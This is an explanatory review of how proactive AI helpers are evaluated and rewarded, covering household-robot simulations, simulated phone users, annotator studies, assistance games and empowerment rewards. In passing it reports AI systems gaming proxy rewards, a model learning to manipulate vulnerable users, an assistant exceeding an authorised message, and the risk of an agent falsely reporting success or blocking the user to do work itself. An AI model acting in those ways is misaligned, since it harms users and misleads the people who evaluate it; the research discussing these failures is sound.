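The test simulates three households over several weeks. The user follows a daily schedule from HOMER+, a dataset of crowdsourced routines. Both the user and the robot act only by moving objects, such as taking a bowl from the cupboard to the table. The user skips any move the robot has already made. If the robot has put an object somewhere unexpected, the user fetches it from there.

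A language model, GPT-4o-mini, simulates the user's response when the robot's move differs from the user's next plan for that object. It uses the day so far and the plans for the next two hours to select whether the user accepts the move, undoes it, or redirects the object to where the user needs it. For example, if the robot puts a laptop on the sofa and the user plans to have it on the desk at 7:40, the user can leave it on the sofa for now, return it to its old place, or carry it straight to the desk. Patel and Chernova also used a scripted user who never responds to the move and just collects the object at the usual time.

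They compared the user's moves with the original schedule, which represents the day without the robot. *Net actions saved* is the number of moves the user could skip minus the extra moves needed to undo the robot's work, as a percentage of scheduled moves. A *perturbed* action is a move the user still has to make, but from the wrong starting place. The F1 score counts skipped moves as successes, undone and perturbed moves as false alarms, and moves the robot left alone as misses.

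| Method | F1, recorded data | F1, reacting user | Net saved, reacting user | Perturbed, reacting user | Net saved, scripted user | Perturbed, scripted user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLaTe-PRO | 0.634 | 0.216 | 2.1% | 18.1% | 16.6% | 11.8% |
| STREAK | 0.677 | 0.002 | −159.9% | 10.6% | 20.3% | 48.3% |
| Plain language model | – | 0.076 | −174.5% | 62.1% | 19.5% | 25.2% |
| GAP | – | 0.388 | 17.7% | 11.7% | 30.8% | 10.1% |
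| Oracle | – | 0.617 | 44.4% | 8.2% | 51.3% | 8.8% |

SLaTe-PRO and STREAK are earlier methods that predict the user's next moves from past routines. GAP, Patel and Chernova's own method, groups moves into goals such as breakfast, predicts which goal comes next, and avoids repeating a placement the user has just rejected. The oracle is given every future move and acts one time step ahead. Even the oracle saves the reacting user less than half the work, because the user often makes several moves within one time step.

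On recorded data, STREAK looked slightly better than SLaTe-PRO. With the reacting user, it almost never made a move that the user needed.

### Why neither credit nor penalty can be read alone

With STREAK, the reacting user made about 260 moves for every 100 on the schedule, nearly all the extra ones to put things back. A designer who looked only at the share of the user's actions that were perturbed would miss this and choose STREAK, because its share was 10.6%, lower than that of any method except the oracle. Undoing doesn't count as a perturbed action, and it probably kept the share low, since an object the user has already returned is in the right place when they need it. The result would probably have been worse if Patel and Chernova had not limited STREAK to two moves per time step.

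Credit for useful moves is just as misleading by itself. Based on the published averages, the plain language model took over roughly 11 of every 100 scheduled moves and SLaTe-PRO roughly 14. These rates are similar, but SLaTe-PRO left the user with 98 moves to make, while the plain language model left about 275.

A method can do better on one measure and worse on the other. With the scripted user, STREAK saved more moves than SLaTe-PRO but perturbed four times as many actions. Which is better depends on how much effort each perturbed action adds, for example in searching for a bowl. SLaTe-PRO is better if the added effort is more than about a tenth of an ordinary move, and the user would be better off without STREAK if it is more than 0.42 of a move. With the reacting user, GAP stays worthwhile until each perturbed action adds about 1.5 moves.

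A sensible stopping rule is therefore to estimate that extra effort generously, subtract it from the net actions saved, and require a positive result in every household. SLaTe-PRO would fail with the reacting user even before the subtraction, because its savings averaged 2.1% with a standard deviation of 7.5 points between households. The standard deviation for GAP was only 1.1 points. However, GAP's lead may be slightly inflated because Patel and Chernova chose its confidence threshold of 0.1 using the same measures they report.

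### What a replay misses

Patel and Chernova give two mathematical reasons why a replay misjudges a helper. One is that mistakes cause further mistakes. Each error puts the home into a state that the robot has seen less often in training, which makes another error more likely. In their model, the robot errs with probability $\varepsilon_0$ at first, and each error adds $k$ to that probability. After

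$$S=\frac{1-\varepsilon_0}{k}$$

errors, it gets every step wrong. If it starts with a 10% error rate and each error adds one percentage point, that takes 90 errors. At a constant 10% rate, 90 errors would take 900 steps on average, but because the rate keeps climbing they take only about 235. The model assumes that nothing repairs the damage, so it describes the danger better than it predicts any particular robot.

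The other reason is that good help changes what people want to do. Patel and Chernova give the example of a busy person who always makes scrambled eggs, toast and hash browns. If a robot takes over the toast and hash browns, the person may have time to make a vegetable omelette instead, and a robot trained on the old breakfast won't help with it. A replay is guaranteed to find the best policy only if the user's goals stay the same.

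The robot also learns from homes it has already changed, because all the methods retrained every five days on everything that had happened, including the robot's own moves. When the robots watched without acting until the last five days, the saving with the scripted user rose from 30.8% to 36.1% for GAP and from 16.6% to 24.2% for SLaTe-PRO, but fell to only 0.4% for STREAK. A closed-loop test should therefore last long enough to include several rounds of retraining. Training only on the robot moves that the user accepted, an obvious remedy, cut the net saving by 14.3 percentage points.

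No people took part in these experiments. The reacting user was a language model instructed to minimise its own effort, and a real person would have switched STREAK off long before undoing 160 moves. Neither simulated user could take up a new goal, so the test can't detect the benefit of the omelette. Both also weight every action equally, so carrying a spoon counts as much as carrying a cooking pot. The results strongly support the claim that replays can overrate a helper, but they are weak evidence about how much work GAP would save in a real home.

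### Changing the simulated user

The result of a closed-loop test also depends on who plays the user. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* presents PARE, a simulated phone on which a language model plays the user. This user has to open the app and go through its screens to send an email, as a person would, while the assistant can call any function directly. The assistant watches, proposes a task, and carries it out only if the user agrees.

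PARE's benchmark has 143 scenarios involving apps such as email, calendars and shopping. It measures how often the user's goal is met and how often the user accepts a proposal. Seven models, all now superseded, each attempted every scenario four times. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash both met the goal in 42% of runs, but the user accepted 78% of Claude's proposals and 67% of Gemini's. The user accepted 64% of proposals from Qwen 3 4B, a much smaller model, but it met the goal in only 18.5% of runs, often because it couldn't carry out what it had proposed.

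GPT-5-mini usually simulated the user. On 50 of the scenarios, the researchers also tried Claude 4.5 Sonnet as a stricter user and Qwen 3 4B as a more lenient one. Each cell gives the share of goals met, then the share of proposals accepted.

| Assistant | User: GPT-5-mini | User: Claude 4.5 Sonnet | User: Qwen 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 45.5% / 79.8% | 26.0% / 49.5% | 36.5% / 80.0% |
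| GPT-5 | 37.0% / 70.7% | 25.0% / 34.7% | 36.5% / 77.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.0% / 68.0% | 26.0% / 32.9% | 44.5% / 74.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 20.0% / 61.6% | 13.5% / 23.9% | 11.5% / 76.4% |

A rule such as "deploy if users accept 60% of proposals" would approve all four assistants with two of these users and none with the third. The figures in *Proactive Agent Research Environment* only partly support its description of the assistants' ranking as stable. Claude always had the highest acceptance rate, but Gemini rose from third to first on goals met when Qwen played the user. The lenient user accepted three quarters of Qwen's proposals, even though the user's goals went unmet in almost nine out of ten runs.

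The PARE paper suggests using both measures as training rewards, with 1 for a met goal, 1 for an accepted proposal and −1 for a rejected one. An assistant could raise its reward by proposing many small tasks that the user is sure to accept. Goal completion is a better measure, but it counts what the user and the assistant achieve together. Measuring the assistant's own contribution would also require runs with the user alone.

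### People judging single interventions

In *HALO*, 20 trained annotators judged 8,000 responses from ten models in 400 constructed scenarios, with one verdict per response. They decided whether each response was acceptable and gave a reason when it was not. Staying silent counted as a response. The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, reached 72.9%.

The researchers compared two pairs of models at moments when both models in a pair had faced the same events and the same annotator had judged them. In each pair, one model intervened much more often than the other.

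| Comparison | Shared moments | Change in interventions | Change in acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B → Qwen3.8-27B | 201 | +27.36 points | +14.43 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash → Gemini 3.1 Pro | 623 | +28.89 points | −14.77 points |

The Gemini result shows how a reward could rank the wrong model higher. Pro intervened 180 more times than Flash, and annotators accepted 37 more of its interventions. But it also had 129 fewer acceptable silences, so it had 92 fewer acceptable responses overall. A reward that gave 1 point for each accepted intervention and scored nothing else would rank Pro higher. Deducting more than about 0.26 points for each rejected intervention would reverse that ranking.

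The Qwen models differ in size and version, and the models in each pair may have looked up different information before responding. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison therefore can't isolate the effect of intervening more often. It does show that how often a model intervenes is not a measure of quality.

People can also notice faults that a list of sub-goals would miss. In one scenario, the user had authorised a message containing only the words "kitchen sneakers". Qwen3.8-27B sent only those words, and the annotator accepted the message. Claude Opus 5.5 found the same restriction but added a name, a place and a request for Saturday morning, which the annotator judged excessive. Both models sent a message to the right person, so a check for "message sent" would have credited both.

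However, the annotators were judging help meant for somebody else. Each test also replayed events up to one moment and ended with the model's response, so no user could react to it and earlier interruptions couldn't affect later ones. These judgements therefore can't replace a closed-loop test.

### What people say they would accept

*Foundations of Proactive Agents* asked 30 people, mostly students and all frequent users of language models, to imagine being the user in 14 scenarios. One question was how far an agent should go without asking. In one scenario, the user wants to approve every study session before the agent adds it to the calendar. One agent asks first, while another adds a good session and then reports it.

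In four scenarios where the two agents' work was equally good, participants favoured the one that matched the user's preferred depth of intervention in 88.3% of 120 choices. They were less tolerant of acting without permission than of asking unnecessarily. When the user had asked to approve everything, participants favoured an agent that asked but left out a detail over one that got everything right without asking in 68.3% of choices. When the user had delegated the task, they favoured an incomplete job done without asking over a complete one that waited for approval in only 15.0% of choices. A reward that penalises both errors equally would not reflect these preferences.

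In three other scenarios, which drew 90 responses, the help competed with the user's current work, for example by using up an AI allowance they needed for a job application. Only 26.7% of responses accepted correct help in these scenarios. Willingness rose to 97.8% for work done while the user slept, even though it would need correcting the next morning. The alternative in the overnight question was to do the work from scratch, which made the flawed version more attractive. When participants simply said whether they would accept immediate and overnight help, the difference was 67.7 points (95% confidence interval 52.2 to 82.2).

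In Patel and Chernova's terms, the same help can have a positive or negative value depending on what it displaces. A penalty for wrong actions would not apply when the value is negative for this reason, because the immediate help is still correct.

These are stated choices, so they can't show what people would do. Participants didn't experience the consequences, such as missing a deadline, spending a morning correcting a draft, or putting up with an agent for a week. The scenarios also stated the user's wishes, so the 88.3% partly measures whether participants wanted agents to follow instructions. In a real home, the helper would often have to guess them. Agreeing to overnight work also doesn't mean that a person would use it or benefit from it.

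### Letting people use the helper

A designer still needs a study in which people do their own tasks with the helper on some days and without it on others, in random order. The study should record the time and effort people spend, including on correcting the helper, and collect ratings after delayed problems have had time to appear. Participants should know only what ordinary users would, unlike the programmers in the PPP study, who could see a correct solution.

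An average can hide harm to a few people. Williams and colleagues' model learned to exploit the 2% of simulated users who were easy to influence. If 2% of real users are vulnerable in the same way, a study of 30 people has only a 45% chance of including at least one of them. Raising that chance to 95% would take 149 people, and the designer would still have to notice the harm. So one unauthorised purchase or clear case of manipulation should stop deployment, even if the average result is good.

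### Checking that more reward means more satisfaction

A helper can pass a user study even if its reward favours the wrong behaviour, as long as training happened to stop early enough. Further training would make it worse. To check for this, the designer can save versions of the helper at several stages of training and have people use and rate them without knowing which is which.

Suppose the proxy reward counts the helper's steps, but the user enjoys making coffee and is happiest when the helper does about three of the ten. Five versions of the helper saved during training do 0, 3, 6, 9 and 10 steps. The reward's ranking matches the user's preference in only two of the ten possible pairs, those where the three-step and six-step versions beat the one that does nothing. A designer who compared only the first two versions would have found perfect agreement. The check therefore needs to include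 versions from late in training, when the reward is highest and gaming is most likely.

Language models are poor substitutes for human raters. In simulated tests in *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, two language-model judges rated Claude Opus 5 at 4.72 out of 5 for understandability and 4.60 for technical competence, even though it chose the user's preferred depth of intervention in only 52.4% of tasks. Across all runs, the judges' trust ratings correlated at 0.70 with how well the agent did the work but at only 0.23 with whether it respected the user's preference. When the human participants rated simulated week-long logs in which the work was always correct, their trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale after an agent went from respecting the user's preference to ignoring it. Their trust rose by only 1.27 points when the agent went back to respecting it.

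If people clearly prefer a version of the helper with a lower reward, the designer should stop and correct the reward. The ratings can help refit its weights by regression, as in PARADISE, but new raters must then test the helper that the refitted reward produces.

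## Rewards that do not need a list of correct sub-goals

Refitting the weights can't fix a reward whose list of sub-goals is wrong, and for many tasks nobody can write a reliable list. No designer can foresee everything that would help someone with a day's email, and a cook may not know what they want until they have looked in the fridge. The designer can instead learn a reward from people's judgements of help, train the helper in a game where it shares the user's reward without knowing what that reward is, or reward the helper for increasing the range of outcomes the user can bring about.

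### Learning what people accept

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive Agent*, trained a language model to judge whether a person would want an offer of help. The reward is 1 if the user accepts the offer, or if the helper stays silent and the user needs nothing, and 0 otherwise. The table shows how often the trained judge and GPT-4o, which was not trained for this task, agreed with human annotators in each of four cases.

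| Case | Coffee example | Reward | Trained judge agrees | GPT-4o agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed need | The user can't find the milk, and the helper stays silent | 0 | 24 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
| Correct silence | The user is managing well, and the helper stays silent | 1 | 26 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Correct offer | The helper offers to find the milk, and the user accepts | 1 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
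| False offer | The helper offers help to a user who needs none | 0 | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

An unsuitable offer to someone who does need help also earns 0, although it is not one of the four cases.

This reward has no explicit penalty, but it implies a threshold for intervening. An offer earns 1 if the user accepts it, and silence earns 1 if the user needs nothing. A missed need and an unwanted offer are therefore equally bad, and the helper should make an offer when the user is more likely to accept it than to need nothing.

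To collect the judgements, Lu and colleagues had nine language models suggest tasks in response to events in coding, writing and daily life. Three annotators accepted or rejected each suggestion, or rejected them all if they saw no need for help, and the majority decided. The researchers kept 120 of the resulting 1,760 entries for testing. The trained judge, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, matched the majority on 110 of the 120 (an F1 of 91.8%), about as often as the annotators agreed with one another. Its ten errors were all in cases where the assistant stayed silent. GPT-4o approved 119 of the 120 responses, so a designer can't rely on asking a general-purpose model what users would want.

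In Lu and colleagues' experiments, having a good judge of offers was not enough to produce a good assistant. They trained two small models on 6,790 generated events and tested them on the 233 real events in ProactiveBench, the benchmark that Fu and colleagues later used for PRISM. Training reduced the better model's share of unwanted offers only from 56.0% to 50.2%. When GPT-4o could revise its offers after feedback from the judge, it often made no offer at all, and its recall dropped from 98% to 57%.

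Annotators' verdicts describe a typical person, but users differ. *ProPerSim* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) trained a separate assistant for each of 32 simulated people in a simulated home. Every two and a half minutes, the assistant either makes a suggestion or stays silent. A language model playing the user gives one point each for content, frequency, timing, and a clear and safe manner. Kim and colleagues drew up these criteria with the help of a survey of 353 people.

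At each decision, the assistant produces two candidate responses, and the simulated user rates both. Each night, *direct preference optimisation* adjusts the assistant to make the higher-rated responses more likely. Over 14 simulated days, the average rating rose from 2.2 to 3.3 out of 4. The assistant made 24 suggestions an hour at first, one at every opportunity, and about six an hour by the end. A version that saw its past ratings but was not trained scored about 2.5 on the last day.

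The gains varied between simulated users. One, who wanted debate material early in the morning and reflective suggestions late at night, gave an average rating of only about 2.5 after training. Three graduate students judged 92.6% of the simulated ratings reasonable, but no real person used the assistant in daily life. Many people would find a suggestion every ten minutes exhausting.

### Learning from what experts did next

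Some organisations already have records of experts helping people. *Grounded in Reality* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used conversations between pharmacists and patients to train an assistant that asks about symptoms. Its method, Learn-to-Ask, stops a recorded conversation at some point and has a language model list the important facts that the pharmacist then obtained. These facts become the target for the assistant's next question.

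The reward has two parts. $R_a$ is 1 if the question targets one of those facts, 0.5 if it is relevant but imprecise, and 0 if it is irrelevant. $R_s$ is 1 if the assistant correctly decides whether to continue or stop, and 0 otherwise. Leaving aside a term for format and length, the total is

$$R=R_s\,(1+\beta R_a),$$

where $\beta$ sets the importance of a good question. Because the parts are multiplied, even an excellent question earns nothing once the pharmacist had all the necessary facts. The record thus tells the assistant when to stop, and the designer does not have to set a penalty for extra questions.

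Wei and colleagues used 1,600 conversations for training and 400 for testing. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the share of precisely targeted questions rose from 13% to 41%, and the share of conversations it ended at the right point rose from 16% to 93%. Training it instead to imitate the pharmacist's next message gave 8% and 74%. Without the reward for stopping, it ended only 2% of conversations at the right point. Like the reward, these scores compare the model's output with the pharmacist's later questions, so they measure agreement with the experts rather than benefit to patients.

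The assistant also learns the experts' omissions. If pharmacists rarely asked about allergies, the assistant would earn little reward for asking about them. Wei and colleagues suggest penalising any conversation that ends without an essential safety question, but this again needs a short list of required sub-goals.

### Accepted help that does not help

People often accept help before they can tell whether it is good. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers et al., 2025) describes programmers who accept a large block of suggested code and then spend time fixing the one part that rests on a wrong assumption. A judge trained on acceptance would reward the block in full.

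The acceptance rate can also rise because of how the designer counts acceptance. Lu and colleagues let models offer up to three tasks at once and counted the whole set as accepted if any one task was accepted. GPT-4o's false-alarm rate fell from 52% to 36%, but the user had more suggestions to read.

Wei and colleagues' assistant went into a commercial service that recommends over-the-counter medicines. They report that its conversations led to a purchase 1.87 times as often as those in earlier data from a parallel service run by people. This comparison was not randomised, although the company also ran a four-week randomised test against its previous model. More importantly, a purchase is a form of acceptance, which benefits the company immediately but helps the patient only if the medicine was right.

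The usual reply is that designers can collect better data. Annotators can judge an assistant's silences as well as its offers, as they did for Lu and colleagues. Designers can also measure later outcomes, as Ellis and colleagues did when they counted how many characters programmers deleted from code they had accepted.

### Sharing a reward that only the user knows

In an assistance game, the assistant is trained to help a user whose goal only the user knows. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to Fern and colleagues (2014), who called it a hidden-goal Markov decision process, and to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016), who called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

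The game has a set of states, a set of actions for each player, and reward parameters $\theta$ that describe the user's goal. At the start, $\theta$ is drawn from a *prior*, a set of probabilities over possible goals. The user sees $\theta$ and the helper doesn't. At each step $t$, the user takes action $a^H_t$, the helper takes action $a^R_t$ on the basis of everything it has seen so far, and both receive the same reward. Given a policy $\pi_H$ for the user, the best helper policy $\pi_R$ maximises

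$$J(\pi_H,\pi_R)=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}R(s_t,a^H_t,a^R_t;\theta)\Big].$$

If $R$ measures the value the user gets minus the effort both players spend, and there is no discounting, this reward ranks helpers exactly as the true objective does. The true objective also subtracts what $R$ would have been without the helper, but that amount is the same whatever the helper does, so it doesn't change the ranking. This reward also removes the incentive to reach the coffee machine's switch before the user, because a correct sub-goal earns the same whoever completes it.

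Suppose the shared reward in the coffee example is the number of steps the user saves. Coffee and tea are equally likely, switching on the right appliance saves two steps, and switching on the wrong one adds two. Once the user reaches for a tin, the helper is 90% sure of the drink. Let $e$ be the effort of answering a question, in steps.

| Helper's plan | If coffee | If tea | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
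| Switch on the coffee machine now | +2 | −2 | 0 |
| Switch it on now, and add the kettle if the user reaches for the tea | +1.8 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| Wait for the user to reach for a tin, then switch on the matching appliance | +1.6 | +1.6 | 1.6 |
| Ask, then switch on the right appliance | $2-e$ | $2-e$ | $2-e$ |

Waiting is twice as good as guessing and correcting the mistake later, and asking is better than waiting if answering takes less effort than 0.4 of a step. The designer did not have to set a penalty for irrelevant actions or questions, because the helper's reward already falls when the user loses two steps to a wrong guess or spends effort answering a question.

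### Building houses with a hidden plan

Until recently, researchers had only solved assistance games with about 20 possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw and colleagues built an assistance game in a version of the video game Minecraft, where the user builds a house from blocks and the helper can't see the plan. The space measures 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, and the game has more than $10^{400}$ possible goals.

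If $d(s,\theta)$ is the number of blocks that someone would have to place or break to turn state $s$ into the planned house, an action that leads to state $s'$ earns

$$R=d(s,\theta)-d(s',\theta).$$

According to the accompanying text, a correct block earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1, although the published formula has the opposite sign. The reward is the same kind of difference as in potential-based shaping, so the helper can't gain by repeatedly placing and breaking the same block.

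PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning method, failed in this game. Early in training most of the helper's blocks were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing, as the Smart Help robot did when its penalty applied from the start. The reward also depended on what the user did, which made it hard to learn which of the helper's actions had helped. Rewarding the helper only for its own blocks and adding a training signal for correct blocks raised its share of the house to just 7%. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that rewarding a helper only for its own work could lead it to stop the user from acting so that it can do the work itself.

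The paper's method, AssistanceZero, uses a neural network to predict which block belongs in each position and what the user will do next. The helper then uses these predictions to simulate possible sequences of actions and choose a good one. The table compares AssistanceZero with a helper trained to imitate an experienced player. The first three columns of results come from tests with a simulated user, and the ratings come from people.

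| Helper | House completed | User's actions | Share built by helper | Rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – | – |
| Imitation of a human helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% | 3.1 |
| Experienced human player | – | – | – | 4.0 |

In the human study, each participant built the same house five times, once for practice, then alone and with each of the three helpers in random order. Participants needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They especially liked how it learned from corrections. When it built something wrongly and the user broke one or two of the blocks, it broke the rest.

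### The prior and the model of the user

An assistance game replaces a single list of sub-goals with probabilities over many possible lists. In the Minecraft game, the training program had the plan of every house and scored each block against it. If no $\theta$ in the kitchen includes sugar, the helper won't learn to bring it. A goal with a prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever the user does, so a helper that gives only coffee and tea a nonzero prior will infer that someone making hot chocolate is making one of those.

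The helper also needs a model of how people behave. In the coffee example, the model gives someone making tea a one in ten chance of reaching for the coffee tin. Suppose the tin stands in front of the tea, so that people making tea reach for it half the time. When a user reaches for the tin, the true probability that they are making coffee is then 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or 64%. The helper still calculates 90%, so when it infers coffee it will be wrong 36% of the time instead of 10%.

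Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of the user. Models trained only to earn reward predicted people's actions badly and finished 99% to 100% of a house in ten minutes, while people finished 80%. Models that imitated people predicted their actions well but built too slowly, because small mistakes accumulated. The most useful models combined imitation with planning. One of these finished 75% of a house in ten minutes, and the final AssistanceZero helper trained with it.

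These results are also the best answer to the objection. The imitation data came from only 18 sessions with five people, and the prior came from a collection of existing houses, yet the helper was useful to real players building houses it had never seen. However, those players had a definite plan to follow, whereas someone planning dinner may have no fixed $\theta$ for the helper to discover.

For language-model assistants, Laidlaw and colleagues propose drawing goals from a large set of written task descriptions. One language model would play the user, and another would judge whether the task was completed. The assistant would then earn nothing for falsely reporting success, unless it also fooled the judge. They had not tested this proposal.

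### Increasing what the user can do

Both learned acceptance and assistance games depend on some idea of what people want. *Empowerment* measures how much a person's actions can change what happens next, whatever they want. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, define it for a state $s$ as

$$\mathcal E(s)=\max_{p(A)} I(A;S_T\mid s),$$

where $A$ is a sequence of $T$ actions by the user and $S_T$ is the state it leads to. $I$ is *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing the actions reveals about the outcome. The maximum is over all the ways in which the user might choose actions. If every sequence has one definite outcome, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different outcomes the user can reach.

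Suppose a heavy crate blocks the cupboard that holds the coffee and tea, so the user can only drink water or leave the kitchen. With these two outcomes, the user's empowerment is 1 bit. If the helper moves the crate, the user can also have coffee or tea, and the four outcomes give 2 bits. The helper has done something useful without guessing which drink the user wants.

Du and colleagues add empowerment to whatever reward the task already has:

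$$R=R_{\text{original}}+c_{\text{emp}}\,\mathcal E_{\text{human}}.$$

The experiment used a grid where heavy blocks surround a simulated person and the helper can move the blocks. It compared the method with helpers that infer the person's goal from a list of candidates. Each result covers 100 trials, and the average number of steps excludes failed trials.

| Helper | Person reaches the goal | Average steps |
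|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100% | 1.91 |
| Infers it from two candidates, including the right one | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers it from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers it with every square as a candidate | 50% | 2.27 |
| Increases empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

The helpers that inferred goals failed when they put a block on top of the real goal. The person then waited beside it, which gave the helper no further evidence, so neither moved again. The helper rewarded for empowerment avoided this problem, but the person took nearly twice as long with it as with a helper that had a short, correct list of goals.

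In a study with 20 people, the helper shared control of a simulated spacecraft without knowing where the user wanted to land. Calculating empowerment took too long, so Du and colleagues simulated ten random continuations and used the spread of the final positions as a bonus. People landed successfully 33% of the time when the helper was trained with this bonus, compared with 17% without it. The helper mainly steadied the craft and slowed it down, which made it easier to steer.

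### Counting only what the user's choices change

The maximum in Du and colleagues' definition includes outcomes the user would never choose. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) instead measures *effective empowerment*, the influence that the user's actual choices have while the helper is present:

$$\mathcal E(\pi_H,\pi_R)=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,I(a^H_t;s^+\mid s_t)\Big],$$

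where $s^+$ is a state at a random later time.

Suppose the user is equally likely to reach for the coffee or the tea, and consider only which appliance ends up on. If the helper always switches on the coffee machine, the user's choice has no effect and carries 0 bits of information about which appliance ends up on. If the helper switches on the matching appliance nine times in ten, the choice carries 0.53 bits, and if it always does so, 1 bit. The reward therefore teaches the helper to respond to the user's choice, but a helper that always switches on the *wrong* appliance also earns 1 bit, because the choice still determines the outcome. The user could learn to reach for the tea to get coffee, but few users would want a helper that works this way.

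The method trains a neural network to estimate how much knowing the user's action improves its predictions of later states, and uses that estimate as the reward. The researchers tested it with a simulated user in three kitchens in Overcooked, a cooking game. The helper trained with this reward scored 72, 8.4 and 91, compared with 59, 6.0 and 69 for a helper acting at random. AvE did worse than the random helper in all three kitchens. In one kitchen, the trained helper learned to wait until the user put an onion in a pot and then add another to the same pot, even though a different pot was nearly full.

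The paper also proves that effective empowerment places a lower limit on the user's average reward, if the helper looks far enough ahead. The method doesn't need a prior over the user's goals to run, but the proof assumes that possible goals are spread evenly over all states and that every state is reachable. The even spread is unrealistic, because in a kitchen it makes milk on the floor as likely a goal as milk on the table.

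Ellis and colleagues adapted the idea to code completion. Their assistant learns from existing programs and needs no ratings. For each starting point, a language model finds the longest continuation whose total probability stays above a set limit. The assistant learns to suggest only that much, so it completes the predictable code and leaves the next decision to the programmer. If each word or symbol has a probability of 90% and the limit is 50%, the assistant suggests six of them.

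In a study, 18 participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time. It made 38% fewer suggestions, people accepted them 31% more often, and they later deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted. The rule depends on how well the model identifies real decisions. If the model is confident about something the programmer would have done differently, it will write that part too.

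### When more options are not what the user wants

People often want things that reduce their options. A user who drinks their coffee no longer has a full cup, and a spacecraft that has landed can't go anywhere else. When Du and colleagues set the weight on empowerment too high, the helper overrode people and kept the spacecraft hovering. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of a couple whose decision to have a child limits where they can go on holiday. They would not want an assistant to try to prevent that decision.

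Empowering one person can restrict another. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) examines 106 simulated layouts in which a helper that empowered its user reduced a bystander's empowerment. Rewarding the helper for both people's empowerment improved the bystander's position in 52% of the layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. Across all the layouts, however, it significantly lowered the user's reward. The designer of a helper for a shared kitchen would have to decide how much weight to give each person's options.

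Defenders of empowerment can reply that it need not be the whole reward. Du and colleagues kept a reward for landing and gave empowerment a weight of only 0.001, and Ellis and colleagues used it only to decide where a suggestion should stop. The designer still has to choose that weight or limit, which is a smaller version of the problem of setting weights.

### Choosing between them

| Method | What it needs | Errors it removes | Errors it adds |
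|---|---|---|---|
| Learned acceptance | Judgements of offers and silences, or records of experts at work | Penalising welcome help that the designer forgot to list | Rewarding help that looks good before its results are known, and copying the habits of annotators or experts |
| Assistance game | A prior over goals, a reward for each goal, and a model of the user | Racing the user to a sub-goal, and guessing when it would be better to wait or ask | Confident mistakes when the user's goal is missing from the prior or the user behaves unexpectedly |
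| Empowerment | Observations of the user's actions and a way to predict their effects | Pursuing a wrongly inferred goal | Slower help, resistance to choices that close off options, and harm to bystanders |

The methods differ in how they handle the user who takes sugar, which the designer forgot to list. A helper trained on acceptance can earn credit for offering sugar if people usually say yes. In an assistance game, the helper brings it only if some of the possible goals include sugar. With an empowerment reward, the helper earns credit for putting sugar within reach of every user, including those who never take it.

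A designer could also combine the methods by having the helper pursue the goal it infers while the user is making progress, and switch to widening the user's options when progress stops. Du and colleagues point out that when their goal-inferring helper had put a block on the goal and the person was stuck beside it, switching to empowerment would have moved the block away. They left this combination for future work.
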